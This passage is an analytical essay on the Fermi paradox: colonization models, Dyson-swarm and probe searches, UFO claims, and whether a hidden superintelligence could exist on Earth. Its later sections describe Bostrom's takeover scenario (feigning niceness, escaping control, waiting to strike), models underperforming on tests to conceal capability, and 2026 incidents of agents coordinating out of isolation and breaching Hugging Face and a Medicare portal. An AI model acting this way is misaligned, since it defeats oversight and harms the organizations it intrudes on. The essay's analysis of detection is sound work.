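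This makes colonization a percolation problem, like water seeping into porous rock, which soon stops if too few pores are open. Below a critical value of P, every wave of colonization dies out. Well above it, the Galaxy fills except for small voids surrounded by colonies that have lost interest in expanding. Near the critical value, both the filled regions and the empty ones can be of any size, and Earth could be in an empty one. On a cubic grid where each star has six neighbours, the critical value is about 31 percent, so more than two thirds of colonies would have to stay at home to stop the spread.

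The model assumes that a colony that stays at home never changes its mind and never dies out, since otherwise it or a later settler could continue outward. Hart's objection applies because every colony around the void has to keep its preference for as long as the void lasts. The model also fits poorly with a superintelligence that can design probes whose preferences don't drift. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, a probe may be only two launches from the original civilization, which leaves little opportunity for drift.

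Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, tied expansion to population growth. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, they argued that a civilization must grow slowly to last, and that slow growth gives it little reason to settle other stars. Filling the Galaxy could then take as long as its present age or longer. They also thought that no civilization would keep colonizing for more than about three million years. Population pressure is a strange motive to assume, since sending a few people to another star does nothing to relieve crowding at home, and it does not apply to probes.

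Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues try to avoid assumptions about motive. In their model, every living settlement launches a probe to the nearest available system whenever it can. Only some systems are suitable for settlement, and probes have a limited range. Unlike most earlier models, theirs includes the motion of stars. A settlement with nothing in range can wait until another star drifts close enough, so gaps between suitable systems cannot block expansion indefinitely. The fastest stars travel at about 100 kilometres per second, fast enough to carry settlements across the Galaxy in 300 million years however poor the probes are. This matches Tipler's figure because he assumed rockets about as fast as those stars.

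The gaps appear afterwards, because settlements die. If T_s is the average lifetime of a settlement and T_l is the average time it needs to launch a successful probe, the share of suitable systems with a living settlement levels off at

X = 1 − T_l / T_s.

If settlements last a million years and take 900,000 years to found another, only 10 percent of suitable systems are occupied at any time. If settlements die before they can found another, the formula predicts that none will survive. In simulations, however, some clusters of nearby systems kept resettling one another while large regions around them stayed empty.

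"The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect" gives an example in which 3 percent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years. Earth then has about a one in ten chance of having gone at least a million years without a settlement, even though the Galaxy is inhabited. Longer gaps are much less likely. Under the exponential rule in the paper's analytic model, the chance falls to one in ten billion for ten million years. So in that example, visitors almost certainly came earlier, died out and left no trace that we have found. The paper considers this possible, since a settlement that lasted 10,000 years four billion years ago would almost certainly have vanished from the geological record. In a simulation with isolated clusters, Earth had about an 89 percent chance of going a million years without settlers.

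Both results depend on settlements eventually dying, which in this model includes permanently losing the ability or the will to launch probes. A superintelligence that can repair itself and keep copies elsewhere might last far longer. If T_s in the first example is a billion years instead of a million, the occupied share rises from 10 percent to 99.9 percent.

The paper also suggests that settlement may take too much energy. It cites Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of light speed would need about six times the energy that a solar-system economy of 900 billion people generates in a year. That might well discourage a civilization that wants to send people, but a 30-gram replicator would need almost none of that energy.

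### The speed of light and whether we would see it coming

All these calculations assume that nothing can travel through space faster than light, a limit that even a superintelligence could not exceed if our physics is right. As an object with mass approaches that speed, the energy needed to go faster rises without bound. Its kinetic energy is about 0.15 times its rest energy (the energy equivalent of its mass) at half the speed of light, 6.1 times at 99 percent, and 70 times at 99.99 percent.

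The expansion of the universe also limits how far a superintelligence could spread. Distant galaxies recede from us faster and faster, and beyond a certain distance even light sent today will never reach them. The 4.1 billion galaxies in the table are about 2.4 percent of the 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe.

How often we would see an expanding superintelligence before it arrived depends on its speed, and a simple case shows by how much. Suppose that many such minds began expanding at speed v at the same moment, a time T ago, and that they are evenly spread through space. Ignore cosmic expansion. Their light has reached us from everywhere within a distance cT, and their probes from everywhere within vT. The number of minds in a sphere is proportional to its volume, and so to the cube of its radius. Of the minds whose light has reached us, the share whose probes have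 not is therefore

(c³T³ − v³T³) / c³T³ = 1 − (v/c)³.

Suppose superintelligent minds started a time T ago at places scattered evenly through space, and each has spread at a constant speed v. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, light from any mind that started within a distance cT has had time to reach us, but only minds that started within vT have had time to arrive. The share of minds whose light could have reached us but which could not yet have arrived is therefore 1 − (v/c)³. This share is 99.9 percent at a tenth of light speed, 88 percent at half light speed, 49 percent at 80 percent and 3 percent at 99 percent. It does not depend on T, so it is the same if the minds started at many different times.

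Suppose superintelligences are just common enough that, on average, one should have reached us already. If they spread at half the speed of light, we should expect to see seven more still on their way. At 99 percent of the speed of light, we should expect to see 0.03. So if none has reached us, seeing none on their way is strong evidence against slow expanders this common, but almost no evidence against fast ones.

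The formula gives the share we could see coming if we recognized what we saw. Armstrong and Sandberg think we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy, so the true share is smaller.

Cosmic expansion changes the number of galaxies from which a probe could have reached us, though not much over short periods. Without expansion, that number would be proportional to the cube of the probe's speed, so probes travelling at half light speed could have reached us from 13 percent as many galaxies as probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, which include expansion, give 14 percent for launches one billion years ago and 20 percent for launches five billion years ago, so the cube rule is only a rough guide over the longer period.

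Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, also allows for cosmic expansion and finds a similar dependence on speed. He starts his calculation 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of light speed, self-spreading machines would have taken over half the universe by today if they arise more often than about once per million galaxies. Close to light speed, once per billion galaxies is enough. The threshold falls by a factor of a thousand, the cube of the tenfold increase in speed.

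### Known physics and untested engineering

Future discoveries are unlikely to change these calculations much, because physicists already have reliable values for the speed of light, the energy of a moving probe, the Sun's output, the energy needed to take Mercury apart, and the distances and motions of nearby stars. The mathematics of exponential growth is also secure, though applying it here assumes that somebody can build a machine that copies itself.

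Nobody has built a probe that can copy itself from raw rock. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* reports 3D-printed electric motors and a method for printing neural network circuits from similar materials, and concludes that self-replicating machines are feasible. But printing a motor is much easier than building a machine that mines ore, refines it and prints another printer. In Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical*, the space analyst Morris Jones argues that such starships are probably impossible or impractical, and that simpler probes would be an easier way to explore. Simpler probes may be easier for a few dozen stars, but somebody would have to build every one of them, and the Galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars.

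The other technologies are no closer to being tested. Nobody has made a fusion rocket, stored kilograms of antimatter or kept a machine working for ten thousand years, let alone a billion. Even if a coilgun accelerated a probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, it would need a barrel about four times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun to bring the probe to 80 percent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using lasers or particle beams instead, but nobody has tried those at anything like this scale.

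Crossing the Galaxy within its lifetime requires a self-copying machine that survives tens of thousands of years of travel at close to the speed that present rockets and planetary flybys can achieve. Traveling between galaxies also requires launchers and brakes that work at a large fraction of light speed, and intergalactic space must contain no more dust than Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

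## What astronomers have searched for and not found

A superintelligence that ran on starlight would give off heat, whether or not it wanted anyone to find it. Searches for that heat therefore test the argument better than searches for radio messages, which mostly depend on somebody choosing to transmit.

### Why captured starlight comes out as heat

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat. He wrote of a shell around a star, but *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that he soon explained he meant a swarm of collectors, since a solid shell would be very unstable. In either design, the collectors must eventually release the energy they absorb, or they would keep heating up until they fell apart. Using the energy to run computers or factories changes little, because nearly all of it ends up as heat. Storing it only delays the release until the store is full.

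Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, write the balance as

α + ε = γ + ν′

where each term is a share of the total starlight. The swarm absorbs α and gets ε from other sources, such as fusion. It gives off γ as heat and ν′ in some other form, such as laser beams. Astronomers usually set ε and ν′ to zero, so the heat equals the starlight absorbed. The extra infrared light should then match the missing starlight.

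The swarm's temperature depends on its size. If a complete swarm of radius R surrounds a star of luminosity L and radiates outward, then

L = 4πR²σT⁴

where σ is a known constant. For the Sun and a swarm at Earth's distance, T is about 394 kelvin, or 120 °C, and the swarm glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A colder swarm would be harder for mid-infrared telescopes to see, but it would have to be enormous. Cutting the temperature to a tenth takes 100 times the radius and 10,000 times the surface area. *Slysh haloes* (2026) concludes that builders who are short of material would leave warm waste heat, while builders who want the most computing from a limited supply of energy would let it get very cold. Astronomers would have to look for the cold kind at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio.

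*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) raises the possibility that a mind that wanted to hide could also try to make its heat look natural. This would be fairly easy, because dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. Most of the work in these searches goes into distinguishing artificial heat from the heat of dust.

### Galaxies

In 2015, Griffith and colleagues published the best-known search of this kind, which covered about 100,000 galaxies. They used data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in four infrared bands, to look for galaxies whose colours showed too much mid-infrared light. According to Curtis and colleagues, this method could only rule out swarms that captured more than about 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's starlight. A swarm that captured less would look much like ordinary dust, a burst of star formation or a black hole feeding at the galaxy's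 centre.

In the same year, Zackrisson and colleagues looked for spiral galaxies that were too dim for their rotation speed, a method that doesn't rely on heat. Rotation speed indicates a galaxy's mass, and so how bright it should be. Swarms covering most of its stars would dim the galaxy without changing its rotation. Among 1,359 disk galaxies, they found a few that were too dim, but none was a strong candidate. They concluded that at most about 3 percent of nearby disk galaxies could host such swarms. The method is much less sensitive than a good infrared search, but it would also detect a civilization that released its waste heat at a very low temperature or beamed it away.

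Curtis and colleagues made a far more sensitive search of 129 nearby galaxies. They fitted a model of each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole to its brightness in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared. They used the visible and ultraviolet light to estimate how much dust there should be and how warm the stars should make it. Any infrared light beyond what that dust would emit needs another explanation. To test the method, they added simulated swarms of 11 strengths, including zero, to the data for each galaxy, which made 1,419 trials. In galaxies that had stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that captured only 4 or 5 percent of the starlight.

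The light from all 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm. For quiet galaxies without a dominant central black hole, the typical upper limit on the starlight captured by swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin was 0.3 percent. Because the sample is small, finding nothing shows only that fewer than about one galaxy in 40 has a swarm capturing a quarter of its light.

Huang and colleagues (2026) used a large sample of about 20,000 galaxies and reported limits of 1.7 to 2.9 percent. However, Curtis and colleagues point out that these limits are based on the Milky Way's luminosity instead of each galaxy's own. The study also left out every galaxy whose infrared colours suggested a burst of star formation or an active black hole, but a galaxy full of swarms might have the same colours.

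In a galaxy as bright as 30 billion Suns, even 0.3 percent of the output equals that of 90 million Suns. A superintelligence could have built millions of complete Dyson swarms in one of these galaxies without being detected. It could also have settled most of the stars, because a galaxy's light comes mainly from its few brightest stars, while small, dim ones are far more numerous and last much longer. Curtis and colleagues credit Lacki (2019) with this point. The galaxy surveys are therefore strong evidence against a superintelligence that takes all the energy it can get, but much weaker evidence against one that only spreads everywhere.

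### Seven strange stars

A swarm around a single star is too faint to see in another galaxy, but astronomers can look for one nearby. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. The search combined visible-light data from the Gaia satellite with infrared data from WISE and the ground-based 2MASS survey to find stars with more light than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres. It excluded stars that showed signs of being young, since young stars often have dusty disks that also give off extra infrared light.

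Seven stars were left, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool and very common. If swarms were responsible, they would be capturing between 7 and 17 percent of the starlight. Korn, Suazo and colleagues found in *Project Hephaistos* III (2026) that the stars' masses, sizes and compositions are normal for M dwarfs, and that the ones with spectra show no sign of youth. This made dust a less likely explanation, because astronomers had never seen such a bright dusty disk around a mature M dwarf.

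The infrared light most likely comes from distant galaxies behind the stars, not from the stars themselves. WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres, so a galaxy almost directly behind a star would appear to be part of it. Some galaxies contain a black hole that is pulling in matter and is surrounded by thick dust. The dust makes these galaxies almost invisible in ordinary light but bright in the same infrared bands where the stars appeared too bright. Radio astronomers found the first of these galaxies more than 5 arcseconds from candidate G.

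The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos* IV, report that in each case nearly all the extra infrared light comes from a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. A swarm at the inferred temperature would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of its star and, seen from Earth, would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across. Webb could not have separated it from the star, so a source an arcsecond away can't be a swarm.

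| Candidate | Distance in light years | Starlight captured, if a swarm | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 8% | Probably a galaxy; a radio source coincides with the star |
| B | 690 | 7% | Very probably a galaxy; radio and infrared sources coincide about 3 arcseconds away |
| C | 716 | 14% | Very probably a galaxy; a faint one lies 0.4 arcseconds from the infrared source |
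| D | 690 | 16% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 896 | 8% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
| F | 864 | 17% | Unsettled; marginal signs of a background source |
| G | 815 | 13% | Background galaxy, found by radio telescopes |

The assessments of A, B, C and F come from Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They checked whether the infrared light was centred on the star and searched older, deeper images for anything nearby. Using the same check, they found no obvious contamination at candidate D, where Webb shows a galaxy, so the lack of clear contamination at F is not much reason to think F is different.

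Suazo and colleagues originally estimated that chance alignments could explain only two or three of the candidates. They put the odds of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 1 in 80,000, and applied those odds to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the two longer wavelengths. But some of those stars were in that group only because a galaxy's light had made them bright enough for WISE to detect, according to Zackrisson and colleagues, who include Suazo's co-authors. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. That is too many, since some of the galaxies would show up in visible light and fail other tests, but it makes seven chance alignments much less surprising.

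Another candidate appeared in September 2026. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) reports extra light at 12 micrometres that shows up in every available exposure from the cold phase of the WISE mission and is centred near the star. According to the paper, warm dust is a plausible explanation, but a hidden background source can't be excluded. The source is probably a galaxy, since all three Hephaistos candidates with a settled explanation were galaxies.

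Even if every candidate had an ordinary explanation, these surveys would miss some swarms. The five million stars searched are at most 0.005 percent of the stars in the Galaxy. A swarm that hid its star completely would not be in the sample, which includes only stars that Gaia detected. WISE would also miss ways of taking energy from a star that give off very little heat. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes a scheme for tapping a star's rotation that would give off about a hundred-millionth as much heat as a full Dyson swarm. The only clue might be a star with an odd rotation rate. A first search found two candidates, but both have other sources nearby that sharper images would need to rule out.

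### Radio signals and small probes

Radio searches have covered very little of the range of possible signals. In 2018, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar calculated how much of that range the major searches had examined, taking into account factors such as direction, distance, frequency, strength and how often a signal repeats. The fraction was about the same as the volume of a large hot tub compared with that of all Earth's oceans, which is too small a sample to conclude that there are no signals. Later searches, including one of 97 nearby galaxies in 2023, have covered more of the range and also found nothing.

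The comparison depends on how wide a range of signals one considers. A powerful beacon aimed at Earth on an obvious frequency would be much easier to find than most of them. But Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, complains that searchers favour radio without good reason and set aside signals that never repeat, because nobody can check them. Requiring a signal to repeat is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it would also exclude a real signal sent only once.

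Searches for objects in the Solar System have covered even less of what would need to be searched. Ivliev expects a superintelligence to spread with probes of about 10 kilograms. Accelerating one to a hundredth of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about nine hours of the sunlight falling on a square kilometre at Earth's distance. No infrared survey would detect that energy use. Ivliev argues that if such probes had spread through our part of the Galaxy, some should be here, so their absence is informative, but nobody has established that they are absent.

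A dark object one metre across could easily drift through the Solar System unnoticed. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile was built to survey the whole southern sky. By a rough calculation, if the object reflected a tenth of the sunlight that hit it, the observatory could record it in a single exposure only within about three million kilometres of Earth, or seven times the distance to the Moon. A sphere with that radius fills about one part in four billion of the space inside Neptune's orbit. Even within that range, the object would look like a small asteroid unless somebody studied it further.

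Surfaces have not been searched much more thoroughly. The sharpest orbital images of the Moon show details about half a metre across, so a 10-kilogram probe would fill a pixel or two. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu argued in 2012 that searches of the Solar System were too incomplete to rule out alien probes. Hart's "Fact A" is therefore well supported if it means that nobody has colonized Earth, but not if it means that there is nothing alien in the Solar System.

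### Claims that something is already here

Some people think we already have evidence of alien activity. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) argues that scientists should treat alien activity on Earth as one possible explanation for some unidentified sightings, though he does not claim to have proved it. He calls a hypothesis rational if it contradicts no well-established facts, is not highly improbable for other reasons and has some uncontradicted evidence in its favour, and he thinks this one meets those criteria. The visitors he describes would be old, secretive and probably mechanical, and would be here to gather information and watch for threats.

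One objection is that investigators have found ordinary explanations for about 95 percent of sightings, so the rest probably have them too. Lane replies that if 95 percent of the balls drawn from a bin are white and we can't see the rest, we can infer that the rest are white only if a ball's colour is unrelated to whether we can see it. Sightings have many unrelated causes, so the explanations for most of them are weak evidence about the others. He is right that the inference isn't certain. But some sightings will always lack the data needed to explain them, even if no aliens exist, so the unexplained 5 percent isn't evidence for aliens either.

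Lane's main example is an incident in November 2004, during a US Navy exercise off the Pacific coast. Radar operators on the cruiser *Princeton* reported objects dropping from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds. Four fliers in two jets then saw a smooth white object, 40 to 50 feet long and shaped like a Tic Tac, moving erratically above a patch of churning water before it shot away. Another flier later recorded an infrared video. Lane considers a radar fault, a submarine, an experimental drone and a distant aircraft, and argues that nearly all of these would have to be true together to explain the whole incident.

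The witnesses are credible, and Lane makes a good case against dismissing witnesses in general. The radar report is much harder to accept. An object that fell that far in that time would average about 11 kilometres per second, as fast as a slow meteor, but in the thickest part of the atmosphere. It should have produced a blinding flash and a violent shock wave, and Lane mentions neither. A faulty reading would explain the report without the unknown physics that Lane suggests alien technology might follow. The Navy has released none of the radar data and only part of the video, so nobody outside it can check for such an error.

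Needing several explanations at once for a sighting is also less of a problem than it sounds, because people have reported many thousands of sightings, and the famous ones are those where several odd things happened together. Similarly, a given star very rarely lines up with a galaxy, but the search that found the Hephaistos stars covered five million stars and turned up several that did.

Lane also argues that secret military technology becomes a worse explanation for a sighting as time passes, because secrets come out. Suppose a sighting initially has a 99 percent chance of being secret technology and a 1 percent chance of being alien, and that any secret would come out at a steady rate over 30 years. Lane calculates that if nothing has come out after 20 years, the probability of aliens is 67 percent.

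A secret had a one in three chance of lasting 20 years, so the 99 percent for secret technology shrinks to 33. Lane mistakenly adds the missing 66 points to the original 1 percent for aliens. Bayes' rule instead compares 33 with 1, which makes the probability of aliens about 3 percent. Lane's calculation also leaves out honest error, which might never be discovered. If error starts at 50 percent, secret technology at 49 and aliens at 1, then after 30 years error is at 98 percent and aliens are at 2.

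The Pentagon office that investigates UFO reports said in 2024 that it had found no evidence that any investigation had confirmed a sighting as extraterrestrial technology. Lane could accept that, since he asks only that scientists consider the possibility, but the reports still provide no confirmed sign of extraterrestrial intelligence.

### What each null result excludes

The searches are much better at finding some kinds of superintelligence than others. The table assumes that the remaining Hephaistos candidates also have natural explanations.

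| What a superintelligence might do | What the searches exclude | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Capture energy across a galaxy | Capture of most of the starlight in the galaxies Griffith's team surveyed; warm swarms taking more than about 0.3 percent in typical quiet galaxies studied by Curtis and colleagues | Millions of swarms in one galaxy; use of mainly small, dim stars; very cold waste heat; galaxies outside the samples |
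| Capture one star's energy | Probably most warm swarms taking a tenth or more of the light of the nearby stars in the Hephaistos sample | Stars hidden completely; smaller or colder swarms; stars rejected as young or dusty; more than 99.99 percent of the Galaxy's stars |
| Send a small, silent probe | Very little beyond a probe that was large, bright or active enough for people to have noticed it | Metre-sized objects almost anywhere in the Solar System, including on the surfaces of most moons and asteroids |

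## Whether a superintelligence built on Earth could exist unnoticed

A superintelligence could also have started here, in a data centre where no telescope would find it. The LessWrong post *AGI Fermi Paradox* (2024) asks where such machines are. It uses the term AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a world without AGI has no home-grown superintelligence either. The poster thinks computers are already powerful enough and lists five reasons why we might see no AGI:

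1. Nobody has managed to program one yet.
2. One exists but is hiding, perhaps until it is strong enough to reveal itself safely, or to avoid causing panic. We might even have noticed it and mistaken it for something else, such as a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).
3. Something is preventing AGI. It could be a hidden AGI that wants no rivals, extraterrestrials, or whoever runs the simulation we live in and wants to save computing power.
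4. AGI is almost always deadly, so the only people left to ask the question live in worlds where it has failed.
5. Computers are not powerful enough, or not powerful enough to make it easy.

A commenter replied that the first explanation is clearly right and that the fifth also plays a part. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published it openly. The commenter thought it very unlikely that anyone had made a similar breakthrough in secret, because progress has taken so much expertise and computing power that hiding both would be nearly impossible. Secret projects might become more feasible later, but a group large and skilled enough to overtake everyone else would still be hard to hide.

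The fifth explanation, weak hardware, is better than the poster allows, at least for the past. The poster claims that Watson, an IBM computer from 2011, could have trained a language model like GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and Watson could do about 80 trillion per second, so it would have needed more than a century. Frontier, the fastest computer on the poster's list, could in principle do it in about three days. Weak hardware is a good explanation for why nobody had an AGI in 2011, but a much poorer one for 2024.

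The third explanation looks weaker than it did in 2024, since AI has kept improving quickly and anything that prevents AGI would have to act at the last moment. The fourth depends on disputed claims about observer selection effects and, if correct, implies that no AGI exists here now. That leaves hiding as the main way one could already exist.

### A mind that waits until it can win

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a reason to expect a superintelligence with hostile plans to hide, because it does best to seem harmless while people can still switch it off. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, divides his takeover scenario into four phases. Researchers first build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. It then takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow explosively. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term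 plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the fourth phase.

This phase could be long. Bostrom calls an ability such as hacking or strategy a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. If he is right, a very clever machine might wait for years without ever becoming strong enough to win. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that such a machine might also choose to wait, because a mind that doesn't age can plan over periods that humans rarely consider.

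A simple calculation shows how much silence tells us about such a mind. Suppose that it has a constant chance h per year of breaking cover, either because it acts or because somebody finds it. This is called a hazard rate. The mind stays hidden for 1/h years on average, and the probability that it is still hidden after t years is e^(−ht). If we start with a 10 percent probability that somebody switched on such a mind on a particular date, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it exists after t years of silence as

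P = 0.1e^(−ht) / (0.1e^(−ht) + 0.9).

| Silence since that date | If it hides for 2 years on average | If it hides for 30 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| One year | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| Five years | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Thirty years | Practically zero | 3.9% |

A month of silence is almost no evidence against either mind. Five years is strong evidence against the less patient one but very little against the patient one. A real planner would probably avoid acting while it was weak, so its hazard rate h would start low instead of being constant, and a short silence would be even weaker evidence. If h is zero, as it is for the perfectly hidden mind, no length of silence changes the odds.

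The table assumes a known starting date, but somebody could build a superintelligence at any time. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody builds one, and that it hides for two years on average. The probability that one is hiding now then levels off at about 2 percent, however long the silence lasts, because a long silence rules out only those built long ago. If it hides for 30 years on average, but nobody could have built one until three years ago, the probability is just under 3 percent. Even perfect hiding could not raise it above 3 percent, because that is the chance that anybody has built one.

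### Who has the computers

It is much less plausible today that a secret project would need only some computers and a few researchers in a basement, as one commenter on the Bostrom summary thought. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

A few companies own most of those chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Cloud partners own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anyone training a rival system in secret would therefore have to buy a very large number of chips or rent them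 from a provider that didn't check how they were used.

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than its use, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, recommendation feeds and models for images or biology. One percent of the total would equal about 160,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit, or about half of one large data centre. A rich company or government could probably pass that off as ordinary business. But OpenAI had about ten times as much, so a secret project with only one percent would need a far more efficient method than anyone has published.

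This is good evidence against a secret builder, but it has little bearing on Bostrom's scenario, in which nobody needs to hide the project. A well-known company could train the system on rented chips and publish its test scores while the system concealed how capable it was. Somebody would have to examine the systems themselves to find such a mind.

### What evaluators found in 2026

A superintelligence should be able to carry out AI research without human help, so one useful test is whether the strongest models can. In May, METR (2026), an independent organization that assesses AI risks, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk from automated AI research. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey of how people used the model was too small and coarse.

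METR later spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research from the inside. It found that human researchers were still in control and mostly used the models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

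METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters here.

A smaller test with public results supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes how researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to answer them. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself.) The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped promising ideas because of poor data, and stopped with more than half of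 one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts, but a superintelligence doing its best would probably not make these mistakes.

OpenAI reports faster progress on shorter tasks. In October, its agents completed 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes such forecasts, saying that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks and that the gap is growing. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt the extrapolation, but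 the rise from 13 to 35 percent in seven months is also real-world evidence, and it shows fairly fast progress.

A mind preparing in secret could fail all these tests on purpose. But a model that concealed most of its ability should score poorly for the computing power used to train it, and METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen faster even though training computation had not grown faster. This makes large-scale concealment less likely, though a model could still match the expected trend and hide any ability above it.

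People outside Anthropic also learn about its new systems late. METR's evidence included three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic finished training the first in July, over three months before METR's report. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't sped up overall. Ordinary commercial secrecy is enough to keep the strongest system out of public view for months, even if the system does nothing to hide.

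### How long the 2026 incidents went undiscovered

Several times in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission, which gives some idea of how quickly people notice. The largest known case was discovered within days. In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

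In a quieter case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 19 June. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company emailed the responsible agency 29 days after that, on 10 September, and the agency took a day and a half to notice the email.

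Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found this breach only because it began reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that nobody might have discovered it if the company hadn't sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. In India, none of the affected organizations detected the agents, and the country's cybersecurity agency learned of the incidents from the AI companies, according to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*.

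### From careless agents to a careful mind

These delays probably underestimate how long a superintelligence could hide. We can measure a delay only after somebody discovers the incident, so the average leaves out every incident that nobody has found. The agents also left extensive records on their developer's computers. OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of these records. A superintelligence that wanted to stay hidden would try to leave nothing useful in them, and it would know that the people searching were relying on weaker AI models.

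A small action is much easier to hide than a large one. The Medicare agent read some files and created a small test file, while hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which noticed within days. A mind preparing to overpower civilization would need a great deal of computing power and money, and probably human help. It could gather these slowly to avoid attention, but slowness is risky for a machine that somebody else owns, because a company can stop running an old model once it has a better one. Anthropic trained three successive internal models between July and October. A plan that takes decades works only if the machine first escapes, or if its successors share its aims.

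If abilities improve gradually, we might also expect to catch a less capable system trying and failing to hide before another succeeds. The 2026 incidents are only partly relevant, since the Medicare agent was looking for answers to a question it had been given, and nobody has shown that it was preparing a takeover. But they show that developers can find misbehaviour in their records when they look for it. We would not get this warning if one model was much more capable than the last, or if nobody looked until it was too late.

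Suppose a superintelligence could hide for about a year and a half on average, ten times as long as the Medicare breach went undocumented. If the chance that somebody builds one is 1 percent a year, the probability that one is hiding levels off at about 1.5 percent. If that chance rose to 20 percent a year, the probability would reach about 14 percent after one year with no sign of a superintelligence, even if superintelligences were no better at hiding.

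## Statistical models of whether one should have arisen within reach

The silence is puzzling only if we had good reason to expect somebody within reach. The usual tool for estimating this is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed. It gives N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that we could detect today, as a product of seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

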